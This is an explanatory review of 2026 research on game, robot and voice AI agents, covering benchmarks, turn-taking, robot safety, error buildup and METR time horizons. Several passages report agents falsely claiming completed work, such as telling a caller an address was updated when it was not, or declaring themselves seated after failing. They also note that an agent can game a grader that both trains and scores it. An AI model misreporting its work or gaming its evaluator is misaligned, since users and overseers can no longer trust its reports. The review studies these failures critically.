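The SIMA Team also tested the agent in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. It also beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in ASKA, a Viking survival game. On their first attempts at a selection of these tasks, people new to the games succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA, and the SIMA Team believes that the agent is approaching that level. The researchers could use only first attempts because, after two or three tasks, people understood how the game worked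 and were no longer beginners.

SIMA 2 learned a new game more slowly, without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 based on video. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. A score of 50 or more counted as a pass. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, SIMA 2 passed less than a quarter at first and eventually passed them all. Its average score also exceeded that of people with several hours' experience.

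That result is less impressive than it looks, because the same kind of Gemini score was used both to train the agent and to evaluate it. An agent can learn to raise that score without becoming equally good at the game. A separate trial is more convincing. With a person giving it instructions, an agent that had trained on its own attempts got much further through ASKA than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

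The researchers repeated the process in Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then improved on most of the test tasks in generated natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. This is early evidence that one AI system can provide useful practice for another. However, the tasks were mostly about navigation, where errors in the generated world's physics, such as how a cup falls, do little harm, whereas a robot learning to grasp objects in such a world would learn those errors too.

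The SIMA Team acknowledges that the agent struggles with long tasks, precise control and understanding complicated 3D scenes, and that it remembers only a short stretch of its recent past. Game training also lowered its scores relative to the original Gemini model, by 8.4% in programming, 15.4% in mathematics and 19.5% in science. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which understates a loss of almost a fifth in science, but the decline is far milder than the collapse Yu and colleagues saw after training only on robot data.

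### LeCun's argument against scaling language models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the creators of V-JEPA 2 and the best-known critic of the idea that larger language models will become general agents. His argument has four premises:

1. To act well in an unfamiliar physical situation, an agent has to predict what its actions would do.
2. Most details of the physical world are unpredictable, so useful predictions have to be abstract.
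3. A model doesn't acquire such predictions by learning to predict the next token.
4. A bigger model, trained in the same way on more data, will have the same gap.

If all four are true, scaling up language models will not produce general agents. *VJEPA* (2026) describes his alternative, which is that agents should learn to make abstract predictions at several levels of detail and over several timescales, and use them to plan.

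An agent almost certainly needs to make predictions, but it may not need a separate part for this. SIMA 2 turns images into key presses and still copes with new games. Zhu points out that a model trained only to choose actions may also learn something about their consequences, because it could not choose well otherwise.

V-JEPA 2's speed supports the case for abstract predictions, at least when a robot has to compare hundreds of plans. Pixel predictions are still useful when there is more time or less to compare, as in Genie 3's practice worlds and the subgoal images that guide π0.7. Some uncertainty remains even when predictions leave out detail. A cup near the edge of a counter may or may not fall, but RoboJEPA predicts a single future. *VJEPA* proposes a version that predicts probabilities, but *From Generation to Simulation* notes that only theory and toy experiments support it so far.

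The claim that next-token prediction can't supply the necessary knowledge has weakened most. There was good evidence for it in 2025, when two Gemini models without game training succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of SIMA 2's tasks. The SIMA Team concluded that competent action does not emerge from training on language and images alone. But the model that then learned to play was still a language model and wrote its actions as text. Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, predicted what would happen and checked its predictions. Zhu suggests that a language model could learn to do this from text, which is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next, so predicting the next word sometimes means predicting the result of an action.

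LeCun's case remains strongest on physical contact. Knowing that a tower will fall if hit is different from knowing how far a gripper can move before it hits the tower, and on RoboDojo, Astra did worst at precise movements.

Whether more scaling will close this gap depends on what counts as scaling. OpenAI's newer models control robots far better than its older ones. LeCun could reply that the company may have added robot data, as Playground suspects, in which case the improvement came from something other than more text. That reply defends only a narrow version of his claim, about models that learn only from text, and no leading company still relies on those. The trend of 2026 is substantial evidence against the broader claim that the whole approach will fail whatever data developers add.

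LeCun's alternative still has the same problem. RoboJEPA completed 27% of its pick-and-place attempts and needs more robot data to improve much further. A fair test would give a language model and a feature-predicting model the same recordings of robots, then have both handle unfamiliar objects that slip, bend or spill.

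## Talking and working with people

A robot that can't work out how to open a cupboard can ask its owner. The owner also knows things that no camera or world model can supply, such as which of two reddish cups is the favourite. But to get this information, the robot has to keep up with the quick pace of conversation.

### Answering at the right moment

People usually start to answer within about a fifth of a second after the other speaker finishes. That is too little time to notice a silence and then plan a sentence, so listeners predict the end of a turn and prepare their reply while still listening. They also interrupt, talk over each other, and show attention without taking the turn by saying "mm-hm", which linguists call a backchannel.

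The traditional voice agent is a chain of three models. A speech recogniser converts sound to text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. A small extra model, the turn detector, decides when the person has finished. Suppose the detector waits for 0.5 seconds of silence, the recogniser needs another 0.1 seconds, the language model 0.3 and the synthesiser 0.15. The person then hears a reply after

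0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05 seconds,

about five times the usual human gap. Almost half of that is the detector's wait. Engineers could cut the wait to 0.2 seconds, but the agent would then break in whenever somebody paused a little longer to think. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe this as the central problem of OpenAI's earlier voice systems. They add that a chain also loses tone and pacing.

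A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, did this in 2024 with a single network that processed both sides of the conversation in parallel. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a much larger system, announced in May 2026, that also processes video. In each 200-millisecond slice, the model takes in sound and video and produces 200 milliseconds of its own sound, which may be silence. It has no turn detector because silence and overlap are part of the sequence it learns from.

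A person stops speaking, on average, halfway through a slice, so 0.1 seconds pass before the slice is complete. The model then has at most 0.2 seconds to compute its output if it is to keep up with the conversation. If it answers at once, the reply starts within about 0.3 seconds, plus any network delay. Thinking Machines measured 0.40 seconds, twice the gap between human speakers.

A model that must produce something every fifth of a second can't reason for long, so Thinking Machines has its model pass harder work to a slower background model and keep talking in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-Live, launched in July 2026, divides the work the same way, and developers can pair it with GPT-6 Astra. Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model can't make up for arbitrarily long delays in the background model. Robot builders made a similar compromise by putting a slow planner above a fast movement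 model. In both cases, perception and immediate action benefit from being in one network, while deep reasoning stays outside it because of the delay. That fits the weak form of the central claim better than the strong one.

### How well full-duplex systems manage a conversation

The most widely used tests of timing belong to the Full-Duplex-Bench series. As *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains, the first version plays user audio to a model and checks whether it takes its turn after a finished sentence or an interruption, and waits when the user only pauses. Version 1.5 adds speech that overlaps with the model's own, such as voices in the background, the user saying "mm-hm" or the user talking to somebody else. Version 3 tests whether the model uses software tools correctly after a hesitant spoken request.

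Thinking Machines published the following comparison. The last column comes from a different test, in which a person in a video clip performs an action and asks a question aloud.

| Model | Delay before answering (s) | Handling overlap (v1.5) | Quality of spoken answer (v3, %) | Correct tool use (v3, %) | Video questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
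| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | 46.8 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, extra-high reasoning | 1.63 | 47.8 | 81.0 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | 48.3 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | 54.3 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 | 45.5 | 71.4 | 48.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 2.14 | 39.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |

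Thinking Machines' own model (first row) clearly leads on timing and overlap. Its tool-use score includes help from the background model. But it does worse than most of the others on the video questions, so its better timing did not come with a better understanding of what people were doing.

The table predates GPT-Live. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. The table doesn't include GPT-Realtime-2.1, so the two companies' results can't be ranked against each other. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems.

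A good conversational model answers quickly and stays quiet when the user pauses mid-sentence. The open model in *D2* (2026) answers after 0.521 seconds and takes the turn 99.2% of the time when the user has finished, but it stays quiet in only 21.3% of the pauses within a user's sentence. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, stays quiet in 72.2% of those pauses but takes 5.57 seconds to answer. A model that starts talking at every gap will score well on delay and turn-taking, so those scores have to be read alongside the pause score.

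A chain can also be fast. The one in *HiThink Turn* (2026), which uses a learned model of the speaker's intent instead of a silence timer, answered in 0.625 seconds on average, not far behind D2. But detecting the end of a turn is still hard, even for specialised models. *TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems, and the best one caught 84.5% of turn endings, missing about three in every 20, with a median delay of 0.368 seconds.

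The main advantage of adding video is that the agent can speak when something happens in front of it. An ordinary voice assistant asked to count push-ups may agree and then stay silent, because it responds only to sound. Thinking Machines built its model to respond to visual events as well. A kitchen robot would need this ability to warn someone that a pan is boiling over. GPT-Live-1 can't do this in developers' applications because it accepts only audio and text.

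### Working out what "that one" means

The owner of the red cup is more likely to point at it and say "that one" than to describe it. To find the object, an agent can combine the words with the gesture:

P(cup | words, gesture) ∝ P(cup) × P(words | cup) × P(gesture | cup)

The first factor is how likely the person was to want this cup before they spoke or gestured. The other two are how likely they would be to use those words and to make that gesture if they wanted this cup.

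Suppose two reddish cups stand 20 cm apart and the person is two metres away. Seen from there, the cups are only 5.7 degrees apart. The line of the person's arm passes 1 degree from the left cup and 4.7 degrees from the right one. If pointing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the gesture favours the left cup by a factor of

exp((4.7² − 1²) / (2 × 5²)) ≈ 1.5,

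so the robot can be only 60% sure. From one metre away, with the arm again 1 degree off, the factor would be about 8. Gaze can help too. If the direction of the person's eyes independently favours the left cup by 3 to 1, the combined odds at two metres rise to about 4.6 to 1, or 82%.

All of this depends on timing. A pointing gesture may last half a second, so a model that receives one frame a second can miss it. A transcript of "that one" doesn't record when the person spoke, so a chain of models has to get the timing from another source. Processing sound and video together in short slices keeps the words aligned with the gesture. But scores on video questions suggest that models still often misread what they see, and Guo and colleagues found them especially weak on questions about people's intentions.

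### Whether to ask or act

At 82%, should the robot fetch the left cup or ask? Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, C_wrong the cost of a mistake, C_ask the cost of a question, and e the chance of a mistake even after the answer. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_wrong

expected cost of asking = C_ask + e × C_wrong

and the robot should ask when the second is smaller. Say that fetching the wrong cup wastes 30 seconds of the owner's time, a question takes 5 seconds, and the robot misunderstands 2% of answers. Acting costs 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 seconds on average and asking costs 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 5.6, so the robot should just go. But if the other cup is full of pens that would end up all over the floor, and clearing up takes two minutes, acting costs 21.6 seconds and asking only 7.4.

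Slow speech is impolite, and under this rule it also makes a robot more likely to guess, because a slow chain adds a second or so to every exchange and raises C_ask. The rule fails if the model misjudges p. A robot that is 99% confident when it should be 82% confident will estimate the expected loss from acting at 1.2 seconds, skip the question and scatter the pens. Computer-use agents showed a similar fault on OSWorld 2.0, where they often guessed when they should have asked the user.

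### Taking a correction halfway

Suppose the robot is reaching for the left cup and the owner says, "No, the other one." The agent has to recognise this as a correction, stop the movement, and keep the parts of the plan that are still valid. If the voice model reacts in 0.40 seconds and a movement model like π0.7 can take 0.43 seconds to change course, the response takes at least 0.83 seconds. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels about 40 cm in that time, twice the distance between the cups.

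When a person interrupts a system to correct it, some of the delay comes from the system waiting for them to finish. In *HiThink Turn*, letting the system react as soon as the first words showed an intention to interrupt raised its success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average time to a successful decision from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds. The underlying model and its predictions stayed the same.

Reacting early causes trouble when people change their minds mid-sentence. A caller might say, "Book the Tuesday flight, no, sorry, Wednesday." An agent that has already booked Tuesday must undo it. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues recorded real people making requests and included 21 scenarios of this type. These corrections were the hardest problem for every model they tested. Agents should probably look things up early but wait until the speaker has clearly finished before doing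 anything irreversible.

### Completing a spoken request

An agent that converses pleasantly is of little use if it does not do the job. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures both conversation and task completion on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A simulated caller has a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address. The agent has to confirm the caller's identity, follow the company's policy and change the records with software tools. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up correct and it has given the caller the required information.

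The researchers ran the tasks under clean conditions (American voices and no interruptions) and realistic ones (varied accents, street noise, dropped audio and callers who interrupt). The table shows average results across the three businesses. Every column after the second shows results from the realistic condition.

| Company | Tasks completed, clean (%) | Tasks completed, realistic (%) | Reaction delay (s) | Turns in which the agent interrupted (%) | Irrelevant sounds correctly ignored (%) |
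|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31 | 26 | 1.14 | 21 | 54 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| xAI | 51 | 38 | 1.15 | 84 | 57 |

GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85% of the same tasks. Even with clean audio, the best voice agent scored 34 percentage points lower, so noise and accents explain less than half of the gap between text and voice. OpenAI's model reacted fastest and rarely interrupted callers, but it responded to nearly every cough and "mm-hm". xAI's model completed the most tasks but interrupted callers on almost every turn.

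Ray and colleagues then examined 91 failed calls, all on tasks that models could do under easier conditions. The most common obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and then could not continue. Reasoning errors were at least as common as transcription errors, so better transcription alone would not have prevented all the failures.

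Those models are already old. *𝜏-voice*, from Sierra, the customer-service company where the benchmark originated, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of the rise came from an xAI voice model that reasons before it acts. By September, OpenAI had taken first place on the successor benchmark, τ³, using GPT-Live-1 for the conversation and GPT-6 Astra for the tasks. A later version, GPT-Live-1.1, opened to developers in November and recognises letters and numbers more reliably, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026). If so, it should help with the step that blocked so many calls.

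Unlike a customer database, a household keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. *DuplexWorld* (2026) covers six simulated settings, one of which keeps changing while nobody is speaking. No voice agent completed more than 53.3% of the tasks in that setting, while the best result in any setting was 67.4%. Voice agents therefore have some of the same difficulty with changing surroundings as screen agents and slow robot controllers.

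### How simulated users mislead

The callers in *τ-Voice* were language models with synthetic voices. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that these simulated callers are more patient than real ones and never forget anything. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters by replacing the simulated customer with real people. They recruited 451 participants for 165 tasks from the original, text-only τ-bench, kept the agent the same, and compared the conversations with those of 31 simulators.

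The simulated customers gave all the details at the start, cooperated too readily, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas real customers gave information bit by bit and complained. The agent therefore succeeded more often with the simulated customers, and Zhou and colleagues call the simulation an "easy mode". On their scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

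The size of the distortion depends on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty and measured the gap between the agent's success rates with real and simulated users. It averaged 17 percentage points when GPT-5.1 simulated the customer but about 10 with the older GPT-4o. The gap between two groups of real people was about 8 points, so a well-chosen simulator can give a reasonable estimate of the success rate. Such a simulator is much less useful for judging satisfaction. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale.

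*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest, perhaps because people find ways around problems that stop a simulator. The simulators represented speakers of Indian English and African American English least well. An agent tuned on simulated users may therefore require the most effort from people whom speech recognition already serves badly.

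Both studies are limited because the participants were acting out assigned roles and lost nothing if a booking went wrong. Real customers may be even less patient.

### When a helper slows the work down

When an agent works with a person, the two must also decide who does what. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,000 household tasks in 60 simulated houses. Some have to be done in a certain order, and some include a step that only one of the partners can do. The researchers paired language-model agents with real people and compared these pairs with people working alone or with another person.

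A person paired with an agent needed 1.1 times as many steps as a person alone, and 1.5 times as many as two people together. At those ratios, if one person cleared a kitchen in 100 steps, two people would take about 73, and a person with an agent would take 110. An agent can add steps by fetching an object its partner was about to pick up, or by putting things where the partner has to move them again.

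The agents in *PARTNR* date from 2024, and today's models plan far better, so the factor of 1.1 relative to a person working alone is probably out of date. That comparison is still the right one, but demonstrations of household robots rarely include it. A robot that puts away every toy helps its owner only if supervising it takes less time than tidying up alone.

*μ-Bench* (2026) points out that earlier voice benchmarks treat any second voice as background noise. In a home, the second voice may belong to someone who has a different goal or who lacks permission to give a particular order. If a parent asks for the red cup and a child asks for the kitchen knife, the agent has to track who is speaking as well as what they want.

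### Staying safe around people

When most machines develop a fault, the safe response is to cut the power. A robot on wheels then simply stops, but a humanoid on legs falls over, because its motors have to keep adjusting to hold it upright. Treated as a stiff, uniform rod 1.7 metres tall, a falling humanoid brings its head down at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second,

or 25 km/h. The speed doesn't depend on the robot's weight, but the energy does. At 60 kg the fall releases about 500 joules, and at 30 kg about 250.

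Robots can stop working because of ordinary hardware problems. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a research robot that overheated after five to ten minutes of continuous work and would collapse if the researchers ran it too long. Unitree's popular G1 can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes of rest. At Agility Robotics, a few robots that had been in use for some time began to fall whenever they crouched. Engineers traced the falls to a hardware fault that better AI would not have prevented. A circuit board had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose.

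Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures, away from people, but plans to let them work outside the enclosures once they can slow down or stop when someone comes close. 1X, which wants to put legged robots in homes by the end of 2026, has given its robot a light body and yielding joints so that a fall does less harm. Understanding AI reports that the company still will not accept families with young children into its testing programme. Young children are smaller and less predictable than adult factory workers. Excluding these families is prudent, but it means the first home trials will provide little evidence about one of the most common kinds of household.

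Conversation can't replace these precautions. The fastest agent in *τ-Voice* has a reaction delay of 0.9 seconds. With that delay, a robot walking at one metre per second would travel another 90 cm before reacting to a shouted "Stop!", and a toddler may not shout at all. The robot has to detect how near a person is without relying on the language model, and a legged robot has to keep its balance while it stops.

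### Whether fluent speech makes people trust an agent too much

Some critics worry that people will assume an agent is competent because it talks like a competent person. There is good evidence that an agent can sound more competent than it is. In Thinking Machines' comparison, all seven configurations scored higher for what they said than for what they did. GPT-Realtime-2.0 with minimal reasoning, for example, scored 80.0% for its spoken answers and 52.0% for its tool use. Part of that gap may be harmless, since an agent can take an unexpected route to a correct answer. But Ray and colleagues also found agents that claimed to have finished work they had never begun, including one that told a caller, "I've updated your shipping address", without having touched the record. Invented facts or actions were the first serious error in 12 of the 91 failed calls.

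It is harder to establish that people are fooled. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to ChatGPT's previous voice mode in 75.7% of matched conversations of five to ten minutes, but they were judging the flow of the conversation and were not asked to predict whether the agent would complete a task. More relevantly, Zhou and colleagues found that people's ratings of an agent had little to do with whether it passed τ-bench's automatic check. Customers can evidently like an agent that left the wrong entry in the database or dislike one that left the right entry, and the check itself has known errors. The result therefore shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to success, but not that people always err on the side of trust.

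The same experiment gives some reason to doubt the strongest version of the worry. Real people rated the agent lower than simulated users did, and they objected when it made a mistake they could see. But their conversations were typed, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a warm, quick voice would have. To measure that, researchers could give one agent a fluent voice and a halting one, keep its success rate the same, and have people bet on whether each request had gone through.

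The risk of believing an agent that wrongly says a job is done seems greatest when the person can't see the result. An owner notices at once if a robot brings the wrong cup, but a caller may learn about a wrong address only when the parcel fails to arrive. Developers can reduce this risk without making the agent's voice less pleasant by having the software check the record before the agent can say that a job is done.

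## Why correct steps do not add up to a finished task

Checking the record can stop an agent from reporting an unfinished job as done, but it doesn't finish the job. Agents often fail at long tasks even when they are good at each part, because a single uncorrected mistake can spoil the result.

### How errors build up

Suppose a household robot needs n steps to clear a kitchen, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance that they all succeed is

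P = pⁿ

With p = 95% and 20 steps, P is 36%. With 40 steps it is 13%.

The robot does much better if it notices and repairs some of its errors. If it repairs a share r of them, a step does lasting damage only when the robot makes an error and fails to repair it, so

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If a robot makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs four out of every five errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes the 20-step task 82% of the time. To match that without repairs, it would have to get 99% of steps right the first time. With repairs, the longest task it can finish half the time grows from about 13 steps to about 69. Fairly small improvements in the reliability of each step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

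A robot also has to notice an error before it can repair it. If it notices only half of its errors and fixes all of those, it finishes the 20-step task 60% of the time.

The steps in a real task are not independent. Errors often cluster because some kitchens are harder than others. If the robot gets every step right in half of all kitchens and 90% right in the other half, it averages 95% a step but finishes 56% of 20-step jobs, instead of the 36% it would finish if the steps were independent. Other errors make the next step harder, which lowers the completion rate. On CALVIN's chains of five instructions, Durante and colleagues' small model completed the first in 64.8% of trials and all five in 1.9%. If the steps had been independent and equally hard, it would have completed all five in 11%.

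### Ten models on a thousand cases

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, looked for the points at which long tasks break down. Their test, Embodied Agent Arena, appeared in October 2026 and combines cases from 32 existing sources with a new set on geometry. It has 1,000 cases in five domains:

- Geometry (370 cases) asks for quantities such as depth, size and camera position.
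- Spatial reasoning (220) asks about relations, such as which object is on a person's left.
- Affordance (70) asks where to touch or hold an object for a given purpose.
- Task planning (157) covers household, navigation and science procedures, which the agent carries out through ready-made commands.
- Manipulation (183) covers simulated robots that place, insert and stack things.

In the last two domains, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. A planning task counts as a success only if every required condition holds at the end, regardless of what the agent reports. The table gives percentage success rates for three of the domains.

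| Model | Spatial reasoning | Task planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | 80.3 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | 70.1 | 44.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.7 | 44.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9 | 36.9 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6 | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.6 | 19.1 | 9.9 |
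| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.0 | 19.1 | 11.0 |

Qwen 3.8 Max answers spatial questions almost as well as Astra but completes fewer than half as many planning tasks. This gap is less surprising given that errors compound over many steps. On a 20-step task, success rates of 36.9% and 80.3% correspond to lasting errors in 4.9% and 1.1% of steps. A test of single answers could easily miss a difference of that size, especially if the model never has to act on its own earlier results.

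The 43-point gap is far too large to be chance, but smaller gaps in the table mean little. Each model attempted every planning and manipulation task only once, so a manipulation score near 45% has a standard error of almost 4 points. Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 3.8 points, and the order reverses if the 13 sources of manipulation tasks are weighted equally. The planning scores also depend heavily on 94 tasks from two sources that use written or symbolic descriptions. Without those tasks, Astra's score falls to 66.7% and Fable 5.1's to 33.3%.

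The limits on rounds and tokens also differed between tasks. Most planning tasks allowed 320,000 tokens and eight rounds, in which the model writes code and sees the result. Tasks that involved steering a simulated body allowed two million tokens and 101 rounds. The limits for manipulation tasks varied between batches of runs, and the models ran with different reasoning effort settings. Some of the sources also give the model help it would not have in a real kitchen, such as the exact location of an object.

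### Agents that stop too soon

Records of individual attempts are more informative than the averages. In one household task, the agent had to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bath. DeepSeek's model cleaned the soap and placed it in "Bathtub", which met only one of three conditions because the simulator treats the bath's outer fixture and its basin as different places. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then picked the soap up again, moved it to "BathtubBasin" and met all three. The distinction is partly a quirk of the simulator that a person might not care about, but Gemini did recover from its mistake by changing the part of the plan that was wrong instead of repeating the command.

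In eight other tasks, the agent had to find a seat and sit down, and no model succeeded at any of them. Astra got within 20 cm of the seat and issued the command to sit in five of the eight, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. In one task with a sofa, Gemini and DeepSeek's model issued the command, reported that they were seated and stopped, after 44 and 70 rounds respectively, but the checking program marked the task as failed. Its output doesn't show which condition was unmet, and since no model ever passed, the check may be unreasonably strict. The agents wrongly treated issuing the command as proof that it had worked, much as some voice agents told callers about address changes they had never made.

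The eight failed sitting tasks account for 63.7% of the tokens Astra used on failed planning tasks. Continuing for longer did not reliably lead to success either. When Gemini 4 Argon had to find a plant, it turned and moved for 73 rounds, using 1.95 million tokens, and never found one.

In CALVIN, each model attempted ten chains of five instructions. Astra, Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and Fable 5.1 each completed the first instruction in seven or eight attempts. If every later instruction had been as easy, each model would have completed three in a row about four times. Astra did so seven times, Opus and Gemini four times each, Sol once and Fable never. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but the results illustrate how models that start equally well can differ greatly in how often they complete the instructions that follow.

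Some of these losses came from bad programs. In 65 of the 100 attempts, the model wrote code that failed to run. It later got code running in 62 of them, but only three of those went on to finish the chain, so fixing the code was rarely enough to complete the task. Still, six of 30 attempts with no code errors finished, a considerably higher share, so the errors probably did some harm by using up rounds. They may also be a sign of a weaker model.

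Even a successful recovery can be slow. In one chain, DeepSeek's model lifted a block, lost it while carrying it, and spent rounds 17 to 27 regaining its grip. It finished in 37 of the 40 allowed rounds, while Opus 5.5 finished the same chain in 18. Dropping another block would probably have made the attempt fail. In another task, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target position above a ball, but four later checks showed that the gripper was not holding the ball, which had moved.

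Opus 5.5 recovered better in a task to find the oldest of several archaeological sites, because each correction gave it something it needed for the next decision. Its first two rounds failed before it had taken any action. It then collected tools, dug at three sites, read the ages of the objects it found and put its flag at the oldest site, finishing in round seven.

Simply asking a model to check its work is less dependable. Huang and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 27B review its answers to 18 spatial questions. It corrected one wrong answer and changed two right ones to wrong. When it could also look at enlarged parts of the pictures, it corrected two and changed four right ones to wrong. A review, like a supervisor above a movement model, helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. The sample is tiny and the model is the weakest of the ten on these questions, so stronger models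 may well review themselves better.

### Remembering what is already done

An agent can't notice that a step is missing if it has forgotten which steps it has taken. A computer-use agent keeps its text and discards old screenshots. A robot has far more to discard, since its sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, according to Understanding AI.

The usual answer is to keep notes. *MEM* (2026) describes a robot model in two levels, where the upper level chooses the next subtask and rewrites the notes at the same time:

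(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) ~ π(l, m | o_{t−K}, …, o_t, m_t, g)

Here l is the subtask, m is the text of the notes, o_{t−K} to o_t are the latest observations and g is the goal. For example, the notes might record that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet and gone to the counter. If the camera now shows a bowl in its gripper, the new notes also include the bowl.

To teach the robot's model what to write in its notes, the developers gave a language model a list of subtasks from recorded jobs, marked to show whether each subtask had succeeded. The language model summarised what still mattered for the rest of the job and dropped or shortened everything else. Short notes are quick to process, and they leave less room for the notes the robot writes at work to differ from those it saw in training.

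Fifteen minutes of video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame takes about 230,000 tokens, while a paragraph of notes summarizing it takes about a hundred. Understanding AI described Physical Intelligence's most recent model at the time as using this kind of text compression to remember up to about fifteen minutes.

Notes help a robot keep track of which stage comes next. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that notes raised the average success rate of individual stages in two simulations and on a low-cost real robot, with fewer failures from confusion about the stage. The robot still had trouble with actions that involve a lot of contact. A note such as "The red cup is in the cupboard" can help the robot find the cup, but it doesn't record which way the handle faces or how close the cup is to the edge of the shelf.

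Written notes can also preserve a mistake. If the bowl slips just after the robot writes that it picked the bowl up, every later decision may rely on a false record. The success labels in the training data for *MEM* should help, provided that the robot can tell success from failure at the time, which the sitting agents could not do.

Other designs store memories as numbers instead of words. *NativeMEM* (2026) compresses each camera frame into a single token, which would reduce the fifteen minutes of video to 900 tokens and an eight-hour day to 28,800. Each token can hold a few visual details that nobody thought to write down, but engineers can't read it. *Mem4Act* (2026) feeds a learned memory directly to the part of the model that produces movements. Four of the robot-memory tests it lists have between nine and 32 tasks each, which is a narrow basis for choosing between these methods.

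### From one hour to 27 hours in software

Long tasks are not always an obstacle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model by its "time horizon", which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure.

METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then has the model attempt them all. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. With human time t on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

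P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where H is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that H is 27 hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, but 98% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour.

A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can hand an agent any job of up to 27 hours. It also isn't the time the agent spends working, since models are usually much faster than people. METR (2026) makes both points in a January note by one of the measure's main authors, who adds that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons well at such rates, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

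In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62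 hours.

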